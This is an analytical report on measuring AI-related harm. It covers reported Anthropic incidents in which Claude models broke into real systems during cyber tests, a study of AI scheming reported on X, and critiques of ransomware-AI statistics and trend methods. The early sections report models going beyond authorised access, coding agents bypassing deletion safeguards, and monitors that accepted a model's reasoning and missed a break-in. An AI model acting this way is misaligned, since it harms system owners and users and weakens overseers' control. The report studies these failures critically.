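The result is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test a search well. Even if the search found all four, it could be missing about half of such cases, at 95% confidence. The four may also be easier to find than the rest. Anthropic tested separate monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. If Claude has the same weakness when reviewing, the search could miss some of the most worrying cases.

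One way to measure how reliably the search finds break-ins would be to plant a few hundred realistic ones among the transcripts and count how many it finds. METR's investigation is another check, since its agreement with Anthropic covers interviews with employees and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Faulty tests or faulty models?

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as people intend. Its models had been told that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The newest of the three models had also stopped on its own, which the company cited as a reason for "cautious optimism".

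Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. When researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

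The company now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and the other is recklessness in pursuing a task. The company found no sign that the models had goals of their own, worked together or tried to hide what they had done.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September report but repeats the July explanation, that the model simply believed what it had been told. The reruns make this hard to accept for Mythos 5. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 no better, since that model recognised that the company was real and assumed it was a permitted target. Still, the test setup and the models' lack of care may both be partly to blame. A sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a more careful model would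 have stopped even with the connection open.

Critics focus on the companies' control over their models. In the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) argues that Anthropic knew little about its software's behaviour at the time of the October cases, because it discovered them only in a review begun in July. The dates support his argument, at least for the tests. Anthropic admits that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed or paused some work, but neither is stopping.

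On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the matter as early as that month, according to Reuters. Any investigation would probably have to address the AI Act's disputed research exemption early on.

### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

Anthropic considers the behaviour in the four break-ins unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. There are good reasons to expect it to be rarer there. Capture-the-flag exercises reward persistence, and some of these had no reachable target, which gave the models a reason to look elsewhere. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models lacked the safeguards of the public versions. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three break-ins it examined in depth, and that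 the filters in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of them.

Other differences raise the rate. Most test environments have no internet connection, while customers routinely give agents access to the web, email and company files. An agent with a customer's passwords can do damage without breaking into anything. Some customers give vague instructions, and some try to misuse the model.

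The October cases weaken Anthropic's argument, because many of them came from everyday work such as finding information or filling in forms. According to Сизов, Anthropic itself said that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for search and computer use. Сизов also describes OpenAI agents that worked together to break into websites, including some Australian government sites, while looking for information. A model searching for an obscure fact may apparently query a database without authorisation even if nobody has told it to hack.

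Newer models seem to behave better, though not well. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how well the result predicts behaviour on real systems.

A low rate can also produce many incidents if a model is used enough. Suppose a model breaks into something in one of every 10 million ordinary sessions, a rate more than 400 times lower than in the July search. With a billion sessions a year, there would still be 100 break-ins a year.

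### Misbehaviour that users report on X

Evidence from ordinary use has to come from customers or from companies' records of what customers do. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used evidence from customers to look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the intentions of an AI system's developers or users. They also included related behaviour, such as openly ignoring a direct instruction.

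The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that contained words about both AI and scheming and included a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation. They screened the posts, scored the evidence on a nine-point scale, kept posts that scored at least five, and merged reports of the same event. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,420 transcripts. None was catastrophic, but some caused harm. For example, coding agents bypassed safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

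The 698 incidents amount to 0.4% of the transcripts, but this doesn't measure how often AI systems misbehave, because the researchers selected posts containing words about scheming and the sample leaves out the millions of uneventful conversations that nobody posted. Anthropic's searches include uneventful runs, but they cover only one company's models, mostly in artificial situations.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Growing discussion therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, since adjusting for it still leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold. But this adjustment doesn't account for growth in the use of AI agents. If people used agents three times as much in March as in October, that could produce the remaining rise with no change in how often agents misbehave per use.

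Reporting biases can lead the study to miss scheming or to overstate it. For the study to find a case, a user has to notice the behaviour, have an account on X, and post evidence in words that match the search. Successful scheming is hidden by definition, so the study will mostly find clumsy attempts. But striking posts attract attention, and users may mistake an ordinary error for deceit. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that users can doctor a screenshot but not a shared conversation link. Even so, a user could provoke the behaviour earlier in the conversation and present it as spontaneous.

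A company could avoid most of these problems by checking a random sample of customer sessions, with suitable privacy protections, and publishing how many it checked and how many showed each kind of misbehaviour. Outsiders would still need some assurance that the checkers can recognise misbehaviour.

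## Where claims about the share of attacks using AI come from

Nobody has published a checked random sample of criminal attacks that shows how many involved AI. The best-known percentages come from lists of criminal groups and surveys of victims. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Sloan working paper, attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) is the source of an October headline linking AI to 84% of ransomware attacks. In July, IBM (2026) announced that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled".

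| Figure | Sample | What counted as AI use | How AI use was established | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.83% (Siegel and colleagues) | 2,811 attacks by ten ransomware groups | The group supposedly used AI for something | No method given | Two of the four authors worked for a company selling AI-driven risk software |
| 84% (Semperis) | 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations already hit by ransomware | Attackers "weaponized AI in some way" | Respondents' own answers | Sells protection for login systems |
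| One in four (IBM) | Malicious breaches among 602 breached organisations | Mostly deepfake impersonation and "AI-enabled malware" | Organisations' reports, with no test described | Sells security software and AI |

### The 80% figure

Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker of MIT wrote the paper with Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah of Safe Security, which sells AI-driven software for measuring cyber risk. The paper, dated April 10, 2025, states in its summary that AI "drives" 80% of ransomware attacks. It later attributes 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", a much weaker claim. The authors labelled whole groups as AI users and counted every attack by those groups, so if one member of a gang had used a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all of the gang's attacks that year would have counted.

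The paper's tables show how the authors calculated the percentage. One table lists ten ransomware groups whose attacks in 2024 add up to 2,811, the total given in the paper. Eight of the ten, all except Play and Medusa, carried out 2,272 of these attacks, or 80.83%. The figure is therefore the eight groups' share of the attacks by these ten, and it leaves out every other ransomware group.

Small changes in definition produce very different results from the same data. The table's heading labels all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the share 100%. According to another passage in the paper, the ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which would put the total at about 3,500.

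| Groups counted as AI users | Attacks in the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2,811 by the ten groups | 100% |
| The eight the authors chose | 2,811 by the ten groups | 81% |
| The eight the authors chose | About 3,500 by all groups | 65% |
| FunkSec only | 2,811 by the ten groups | 2.6% |

The last row reflects how little support the authors gave for their labels. For four of the eight groups, they cited CISA advisories, none of which mention AI, as Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. For a fifth group, Akira, they cited an article whose title contains a prediction that the group will use AI in 2025. Only the source for FunkSec, a group with 74 attacks, has a title that describes a gang already using AI.

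Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it relabelled ordinary ransomware as AI-enabled, including ransomware from groups active before the generative AI boom. Marcus Hutchins, another security researcher, noted that one of the groups had stopped operating before the first GPT model came out. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

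These objections are decisive for the groups that no longer existed and weaker for active gangs. Hutchins wrote that he tracked many of the groups himself and that they did not use AI. But someone who tracks a gang mostly sees its malware, servers and messages to victims, and can easily miss a member's conversation with a chatbot. Hutchins and Beaumont showed that the paper had no good evidence for its figure, but not that the true figure is low.

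MIT had taken the paper offline by October 31, 2025, and posted a notice that it was being updated. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. He may well be right, but a figure given to two decimal places is hard to reconcile with the need to find a way to measure AI use in ransomware.

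MIT Sloan also removed references to the paper from an article on its website, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*. The number had already spread by then. In September, Sivesind (2025) had written in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks, and described this as based on comprehensive real-world data.

### The 84% figure

The headline of CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) presents the 84% as a share of attacks, but the article's first sentence presents it as a share of surveyed victims. Semperis, which ran the survey, also describes it as a share of attacks. According to *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026), the company surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, all at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware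 attack.

The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If 100 companies each suffer three attacks, and 84 of them see AI in exactly one, then AI played a part in attacks on 84% of the companies but in only 28% of the attacks (84 of 300).

Semperis also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, and that 44% said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84%, so the headline figure may be their sum. The sum would be correct if respondents could choose only one of the two answers, but if they could choose both, the share who chose at least one could be anywhere from 44% to 84%.

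The 44% also measures something different, because a thief who finds a password by searching a company's internal chatbot has exploited an AI system but may have used no AI of his own. The 40% therefore comes closest, of the survey's numbers, to measuring how many victims faced attackers who used AI.

Even the 40% figure depends on what victims believe, and they may take a fast attack or fluent emails as signs of AI. A security manager may also prefer to blame AI, because an attack using a powerful new technology sounds harder to avoid than one through an unpatched server. The survey's summary doesn't mention whether the answers were checked against logs or recovered tools.

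Other surveys provide even weaker evidence than the one by Semperis, whose respondents had at least been through an attack. Gooding describes one sponsored by the security company CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their greatest concern. Harlan Carvey, a threat analyst, commented that such surveys measure perception.

### IBM's one in four

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted IBM's study of breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM sponsored the study and analysed the results. The one-in-four figure is a share of *malicious* breaches, so it excludes accidental ones.

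IBM says that most of the AI-enabled attacks involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware. Victims may recognise a deepfake, for instance when the finance director says he never made the video call. It is harder to tell whether AI helped to write malware, and IBM's announcement gives no rule for deciding, so the term "AI-enabled malware" doesn't help to define an AI-enabled breach.

The company also reports a 56% increase over the previous year. This is a relative increase, implying a rise from about 16% to 25% of malicious breaches, or nine percentage points. If each year's sample included 300 malicious breaches, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be about 3 to 15 points. That calculation treats the organisations as a random sample, which they probably aren't, and assumes they recognised AI equally well in both years.

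IBM's other well-known figure is that, among organisations that had suffered a breach, more than 20% reported one targeting AI models or applications. This can't be added to the one-in-four figure, which is about attackers using AI as a tool. It also isn't a share of all organisations. If one company in ten suffered a breach in a year, 20% of those would be 2% of all companies. The most common causes of the AI breaches IBM recorded were familiar ones, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services.

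IBM also reported in the announcement that 62% of AI-driven attacks hit critical infrastructure, which in this study includes financial services and energy. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what share of the organisations in the sample belonged to critical infrastructure sectors. If that share was also 62%, attackers using AI showed no preference for those sectors.

### Two answers from the same fraud complaints

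In 2025 the FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud. About 4,400 of them, or 6%, mentioned AI. About 85% of all the complaints fell in a category that the FBI associates with synthetic media, meaning images, video or sound that AI has generated or altered. A journalist citing the FBI could report either that AI was involved in 6% of investment fraud or that it was linked to 85%.

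The 6% depends on what victims noticed and thought worth mentioning. Someone who spent weeks exchanging messages with a chatbot may still believe it was a human financial adviser. The 6% may also include victims who mentioned AI only because the fraudster promised profits from an AI trading program that never existed. The 85% describes a type of fraud in which criminals are known to use fake media, but it doesn't show that they did so in each case. Neither figure covers people who never complained.

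Mengesha and colleagues suggest avoiding such confusion by writing out the question in a fixed form before counting anything. The question should specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. For ransomware, it might be: "Among hospitals that suffered a ransomware attack, how many had one in which investigators recovered instructions to an AI model, per calendar year?" The count would probably be small and miss many cases, but two analysts with the same records should at least get the same number.

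### How detection errors distort a share

Even with a clear definition, recognising AI use is still a problem. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 attacks use AI, and that a detector is right 80% of the time on both kinds of attack. It flags 80 of the 100 attacks that use AI, and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 that don't. In total it flags 260 attacks, or 26%, when the true share is 10%.

The general formula needs two error rates. Let *s* be the share of AI attacks that the detector catches, and *f* the share of ordinary attacks that it wrongly flags. Then:

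flagged share = true share × *s* + (1 − true share) × *f*

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10, which gives the correct 10%. But the correction magnifies random error. If the 1,000 attacks are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%, even though the detector's accuracy is known exactly.

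In practice the accuracy is usually unknown, and the correction then gives almost any answer. The table shows what the same 26% could mean.

| AI attacks caught (*s*) | Ordinary attacks wrongly flagged (*f*) | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 10% | 23% |
| 80% | 0% | 33% |
| 30% | 0% | 87% |

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers would need a set of attacks for which they already knew whether AI was involved. Most such cases come from arrests or AI companies' logs, and a detector that works on attacks by criminals who were caught may do worse on other attacks. Its accuracy would also change as attackers switched to new models.

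The surveys rely on respondents to detect AI use, and publicity can change their answers. Suppose again that the true share is 10% and that victims recognise 80% of AI attacks. If they wrongly blame AI for 10% of ordinary attacks in one year and 20% in the next, the reported share rises from 17% to 26%. That is a 53% increase, close to the one IBM reported, with no change in what attackers did. Nobody has shown that this explains IBM's result, but the announcement doesn't rule it out.

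The errors can also understate AI's role. If 90% of attacks used AI, the same detector with 80% accuracy would flag 74% of all attacks. It overstates the share when fewer than half of attacks use AI and understates it when more than half do.

### How one answer can drive a national estimate

In surveys that ask about money, a single wrong answer can also distort the national estimate, as Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2011) described in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If 1,000 people answer a survey meant to represent 200 million adults, each answer stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the estimate of national losses. That respondent may have misremembered or typed an extra zero, and usually nobody checks.

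Surveying more people improves an estimate of total losses less than one might expect. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so the estimate depends largely on which of those few are in the sample. Errors also don't cancel out, because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report a loss below zero.

A single answer has much less effect on a percentage. One of Semperis' 1,200 respondents can move the 84% by less than a tenth of a point, so the figure's weaknesses are the question and the limits of what respondents can know. But IBM also reports that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than breaches in general. If 99 such breaches cost $5 million each and one cost $105 million, the average would be $6 million. Unless the researchers exclude extreme cases, a single disaster could account for the whole difference. Larger companies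 may also attract more deepfake fraudsters and have higher cleanup costs, in which case AI wouldn't be causing the extra cost.

### The case that confirmed counts are too low

Critics of the 80% figure point out that confirmed AI use in ransomware is rare. Gooding quotes Beaumont as saying he has never seen an "AI ransomware" incident, and other incident responders agreed. She adds that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found criminals using AI for phishing emails, cloned voices and target selection, while ransomware that itself runs on AI remained a laboratory demonstration. Verizon's 2025 breach report also contained no evidence of AI orchestrating ransomware attacks.

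This is good evidence against the claim that AI runs entire ransomware attacks on a large scale, since at least some of those attacks would probably have left unusual traces. It is poor evidence about smaller uses, such as asking a chatbot to translate a ransom note, fix a script, explain an error message or summarise a stolen contract. The victim sees only the finished note or the working script. If the criminal runs an open model on his own computer, no AI company has a record either. Investigators would then need his computer or his confession, as in the Bandai Channel case.

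The correction formula shows how much AI use investigators could be missing, though nobody knows what fraction they actually recognise. Suppose they confirm AI use in 2% of attacks, with no false positives. The true share is then 4% if they recognise half of the attacks that use AI, and 40% if they recognise one in twenty.

Many people now use chatbots to write emails, translate documents and program computers. Ransomware gangs do all of these things, so it would be strange if they didn't use chatbots too. If any use at any stage of an attack counts, a share of 80% may therefore be quite plausible by late 2026, even though Siegel and colleagues had no good evidence for it in 2025. But readers could learn little from a figure defined that way about how dangerous the attacks are.

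### When most attackers use AI

Once nearly every attacker uses AI for something, the share of attacks using AI stays close to 100% whether attacks become more or less harmful. The share of frauds that involve a telephone is a poor measure of harm for the same reason. When AI use is that common, it is more useful to measure uplift, which is how much AI adds to what attackers can do.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into companies, and 10% succeed without AI, for 100 break-ins. If 90% of attempts use AI, but only to correct the spelling in emails that would have worked anyway, there are still 100 break-ins. If only 20% of attempts use AI, but those succeed 30% of the time, the 200 attempts with AI produce 60 break-ins and the other 800 produce 80. That total of 140 is 40% more break-ins than when 90% of attempts used AI.

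For this simple case, with *p* as the share of attempts that use AI and *u* as the number of times likelier they are to succeed because of it, the share of break-ins that would not have happened without AI is:

*p*(*u* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*u* − 1))

The formula gives 0.4 / 1.4, or 29%, when *p* is 0.2 and *u* is 3, and zero when *p* is 0.9 and *u* is 1. It leaves out the additional attempts that AI makes possible, which may matter more than a higher success rate. It also requires that attacks with and without AI be otherwise similar. If the most skilled criminals adopt AI first, their attacks will succeed more often than other people's even if AI doesn't help them.

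Proofpoint (2026), which sells email security, came closer to asking about uplift. It surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April, and 65% of the organisations affected by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint concluded that evidence of AI involvement was "the norm, not the exception" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, 2026).

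But the victims could not know how well the same criminals would have done without AI. An employee who clicked on a convincing email might also have clicked on a clumsier one, and people clicked on many phishing emails before chatbots existed. The 65% figure is reasonable evidence that victims find current attacks convincing, but not that AI makes them convincing.

*Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by Sophos, another security company, is more sceptical and says the hype about AI "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense". Sophos also sells security products, so a commercial interest doesn't always lead a company to emphasise AI. Both reports can be right, because attackers might use AI in most attacks while the defences that stop them stay the same.

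## Telling more harm from more reports

People who want to know whether attacks are getting worse usually compare this year's count with last year's. The count depends on three factors:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

In the earlier example of AI support tools, a public database recorded 5 of the year's 50 account thefts. The table shows four ways the database's count could double the next year.

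| What changed | Requests | Thefts per million | Share reported | Actual thefts | Recorded thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 5 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| More use | 20 million | 5 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| More dangerous tools | 10 million | 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Better reporting | 10 million | 5 | 20% | 50 | 10 |
| Much more use of safer tools | 40 million | 2.5 | 10% | 100 | 10 |

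All four cases could produce the same headline. In the case of better reporting, the number of victims hasn't changed. In the case where people use safer tools much more, each request is half as risky as before, but twice as many people lose their accounts. An analyst who knows the count and two of the factors can calculate the third, but most analysts know only the count.

### A method for separating the factors

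Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to compare two periods using whatever public data exist. The analyst starts with a precise question that names the group at risk, its exposure, the event and the period. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles driven on American public roads in a calendar year.

A question can be too narrow for the recorded cases to answer. If it asks about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, few cases will match, but many will nearly match, such as those of adults, or of teenagers who survived. When near matches far outnumber exact ones, Mengesha and colleagues take it as a sign that the analyst should widen the question.

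Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file by law |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census figures multiplied by the share of people who met a scam, according to a survey |
| 3 | Experts, who give a plausible range | A panel's estimate of yearly attacks |
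| 4 | No estimate | The experts cannot agree, or their range is too wide |

Confidence in the result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker estimate. For example, an exact crash count divided by a rough guess at mileage gives a rough crash rate.

The analyst then checks whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling. The combination gives one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
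|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating: look for causes urgently and consider regulation | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue what works |

These labels can be misleading. In the first table, the much wider use of safer password tools would count as "mitigating" even though the number of thefts doubled. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise reading the label together with the estimates behind it.

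If the analyst cannot tell from the data which way either trend is going, they declare the question unclassifiable. This result is still useful because it shows a government which data it would need to collect.

### The trend as a log ratio

Let *H*₁ and *H*₂ be the harm in the two periods, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ the exposure. The trend in the harm rate is:

ln(*H*₂/*H*₁) − ln(*E*₂/*E*₁)

The harm rate rose if the result is positive and fell if it is negative. Logarithms are convenient here because they turn multiplication into addition and give a doubling (+0.69) and a halving (−0.69) the same size with opposite signs. Mengesha and colleagues treat any trend between −0.05 and +0.05, or about 5% either way, as flat.

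The analyst also gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 1,000 means the analyst is 95% sure that the true value lies between 500 and 2,000. A program draws thousands of random values from these ranges, calculates both trends each time, and counts how often each trajectory occurs. The program excludes any value below the number of harms a database has already recorded. If the direction of a trend varies between draws, it moves some of the probability to "unclassifiable".

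The method produces percentages, which can look more exact than they are. It has no formal rule for choosing the uncertainty factors, so an analyst who is too confident about the estimates will get percentages that overstate the certainty of the result.

### Self-driving cars: a usable denominator

Self-driving cars are a good test of the method because companies must report crashes and also like to publicise how far their cars have driven.

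| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.90 |
| Miles driven | About 57 million | About 187 million | × 3.28 |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 |

The log ratio is 0.64 − 1.19 = −0.55, which means the rate fell by 42%. Mengesha and colleagues used uncertainty factors of 1.1 for the incidents and 1.5 for the miles. Their program gave a 91% probability to "mitigating", 7% to "unclassifiable" and 2% to "escalating". With the same factors, the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from a 68% fall to a 4% rise.

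The mileage estimate is the less reliable part of the calculation. An industry association had published running totals at irregular dates, which were enough to estimate the mileage for 2024. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues started from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, which suggested that its cars had driven about 170 million miles in all by December. They then estimated Waymo's share of the industry by averaging its share of the miles, about 49%, and its share of the crash reports, 68%.

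A company's share of crashes is a good guide to its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. Using 49% alone would give about 234 million miles in 2025 and 4.4 incidents per million miles, while using 68% alone would give about 137 million miles and 7.5 incidents per million miles. Both rates are below the 2024 rate of 9.4, so the rate fell with either percentage, though by different amounts.

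A change in the reporting rules is a more serious problem. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator that collects the crash reports, changed its requirements on June 16, 2025, almost halfway through the second year. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to report some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, mainly those in which another vehicle hits the self-driving car. In most cases, only one company now has to report each crash. Both changes lower the count for 2025 without making any car safer.

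The new reporting rules probably don't explain the whole fall. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 incidents, 740 more than companies recorded. If the cars drove the same distance each day, the rules would have had to remove more than three quarters of all reports from mid-June onward to account for that difference. They could still explain part of the fall, and an analyst could find out how much by applying them to the 2024 reports, as far as those describe the damage, and recounting.

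NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page with the data, warns that the counts may include duplicates and that companies do not have to report their mileage. The average rate could also have fallen because safer operators drove a larger share of the miles, even if no company's cars improved.

The result is less certain when both estimates combine partial sources. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often chatbots encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when Americans turn to them for support. They estimated that this happened in 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The program gave "mitigating" a probability of 59%. Both pairs of estimates rely on the same OpenAI figure for how many users show signs of suicidal intent, so an error in it would largely cancel out. The fall in the rate, from 60% to about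 33%, comes from OpenAI's assessments of how often its models responded badly, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots.

### Cyberattacks on banks: no answer

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many financial companies with at least 1,000 employees suffer a data breach each year because of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Their main source was Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The figures below for the second period are from the 2026 edition, and those for the first are from the previous edition, as Mengesha and colleagues cite it.

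| Breaches in finance and insurance | Nov 2023 – Oct 2024 | Nov 2024 – Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | 117 | 50 |
| Small organisations | 162 | 358 |
| Size unknown | 648 | 892 |
| **Total** | **927** | **1,300** |

Breaches in the whole sector rose by 40%, while those at large organisations fell by 57%. Both could be true, but the size of the victim is unknown in about 70% of cases. If a quarter of the victims of unknown size were large in both years, breaches at large organisations barely changed, from 279 to 273. If 40% were large, breaches at large organisations rose by 8%.

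The sample also changed. Verizon collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers, and the mix differs from year to year. The previous edition covered 12,195 breaches of all kinds, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The 2026 edition covers 22,625, which is 86% more. Finance's share of all breaches therefore fell from 7.6% to 5.7%, even though its count rose.

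Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for its breach data as a whole. That margin covers only random sampling error, and the company doesn't claim that its cases represent all breaches. A larger sample shrinks the margin but doesn't correct for contributors who see unusual cases.

Exposure is even harder to establish, because it should include every attack on these companies. In an appendix to the Verizon report, the cyber risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue notes that the data leave out attacks that failed, were blocked or went undetected. Even if breaches did rise by 40%, an attack's chance of success would have fallen by 30% if the number of attacks doubled, and risen by 17% if it grew by 20%.

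Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there are 1,500 to 2,500 large financial companies worldwide. The number of companies is a poor substitute for the number of attacks, since it stays the same if criminals attack each company three times as often. The researchers also had no figures on how many of the breaches involved AI, so they assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use it in some way. Under that assumption, estimating AI-enabled attacks amounts to estimating sophisticated attacks in general.

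They concluded that attacks were probably increasing, but that nobody could tell whether each attack had become more likely to succeed. Financial regulators might be able to do better, because companies report breaches to them directly.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Three statistical tools can help when the record is incomplete, but each relies on assumptions that attacks often violate.

**Capture-recapture** estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one database lists 120 attacks, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both, the first database has found half of the cases in the second. If it has also found half of all attacks, the total is 240:

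total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both = (120 × 80) / 40 = 240

The two databases together contain 160 different attacks, which leaves about 80 of the estimated 240 on neither list. Even if the assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 200 to 280.

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on many of the same sources, so the assumption probably fails for these two databases. If 1,000 attacks took place, newspapers might cover only 240 of them. If one database found half of those 240 and the other found a third, by chance they would share a sixth, or 40. The formula would again give 240, which is the number the newspapers covered and less than a quarter of the true total.

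The estimate can also be too high. If the databases describe the same attack so differently that an analyst recognises only 20 of the 40 matches, the estimate doubles to 480. The method would work better with two sources that learn of attacks in different ways, such as insurance claims and police records, as long as victims who claim on their insurance are no more or less likely than other victims to call the police.

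**The rule of three** sets an upper limit on the rate of an event that has not happened in any trial so far. It gives the earlier limit of 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 uses without harm. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* uneventful trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If a company tests its support tool with 1,500 password requests and none ends in a theft, the theft rate is probably below 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. At 10 million requests a year, that limit still allows up to 20,000 thefts.

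The limit is even weaker if few of the requests came from people trying to cheat. If 15 of the 1,500 did, the test shows only that fewer than about one attack in five succeeds. If those 15 were all slight variations on one trick, they amount to little more than a single trial. The rule also assumes that the company did not choose the period because it had no incidents, for example by starting the count the day after its last one.

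**Survey multipliers** scale up the number of official complaints to account for victims who never complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research finding that 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American organisation that handles complaints about companies. If that share applied to a fraud with 1,000 complaints, the fraud would have about 20,800 victims (1,000 / 0.048).

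The result depends heavily on the share of victims who complain. The same 1,000 complaints imply about 33,000 victims if the share is 3%, and 10,000 if it is 10%. The 4.8% comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017, before most AI-assisted fraud. People who lose their savings to a fake investment are probably more likely to complain than those who overpay for a diet pill, which would make the multiplier too large for investment fraud. But the 4.8% covers complaints to many offices, so a multiplier for complaints to the FBI alone should be larger.

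A fixed multiplier also cannot show a trend that is not already in the complaints. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose by about half in 2025, so multiplying them by 20 gives an estimated number of victims that also rose by about half. But the number of victims would have stayed about the same if the share who complained had grown from 4.8% to 7.3%.

### Do stable biases cancel out?

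Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out when two periods are compared. If a database records 10% of attacks in each of two years, its count doubles when attacks double. They add that the method of measurement must stay the same.

A rise in reports from one year to another can show a rise in harm if incidents are reported in the same way in both years, but that condition is hard to meet. NHTSA's new rules and changes in who contributes data to Verizon both altered what was recorded, and publicity can do the same.

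The overall reporting rate can also change when the rate for each kind of attack does not. In this example, the public learns of half of all conspicuous attacks and 1% of quiet ones:

| | Conspicuous attacks | Quiet attacks | All attacks | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| Second year | 50 | 3,000 | 3,050 | 25 + 30 = 55 |

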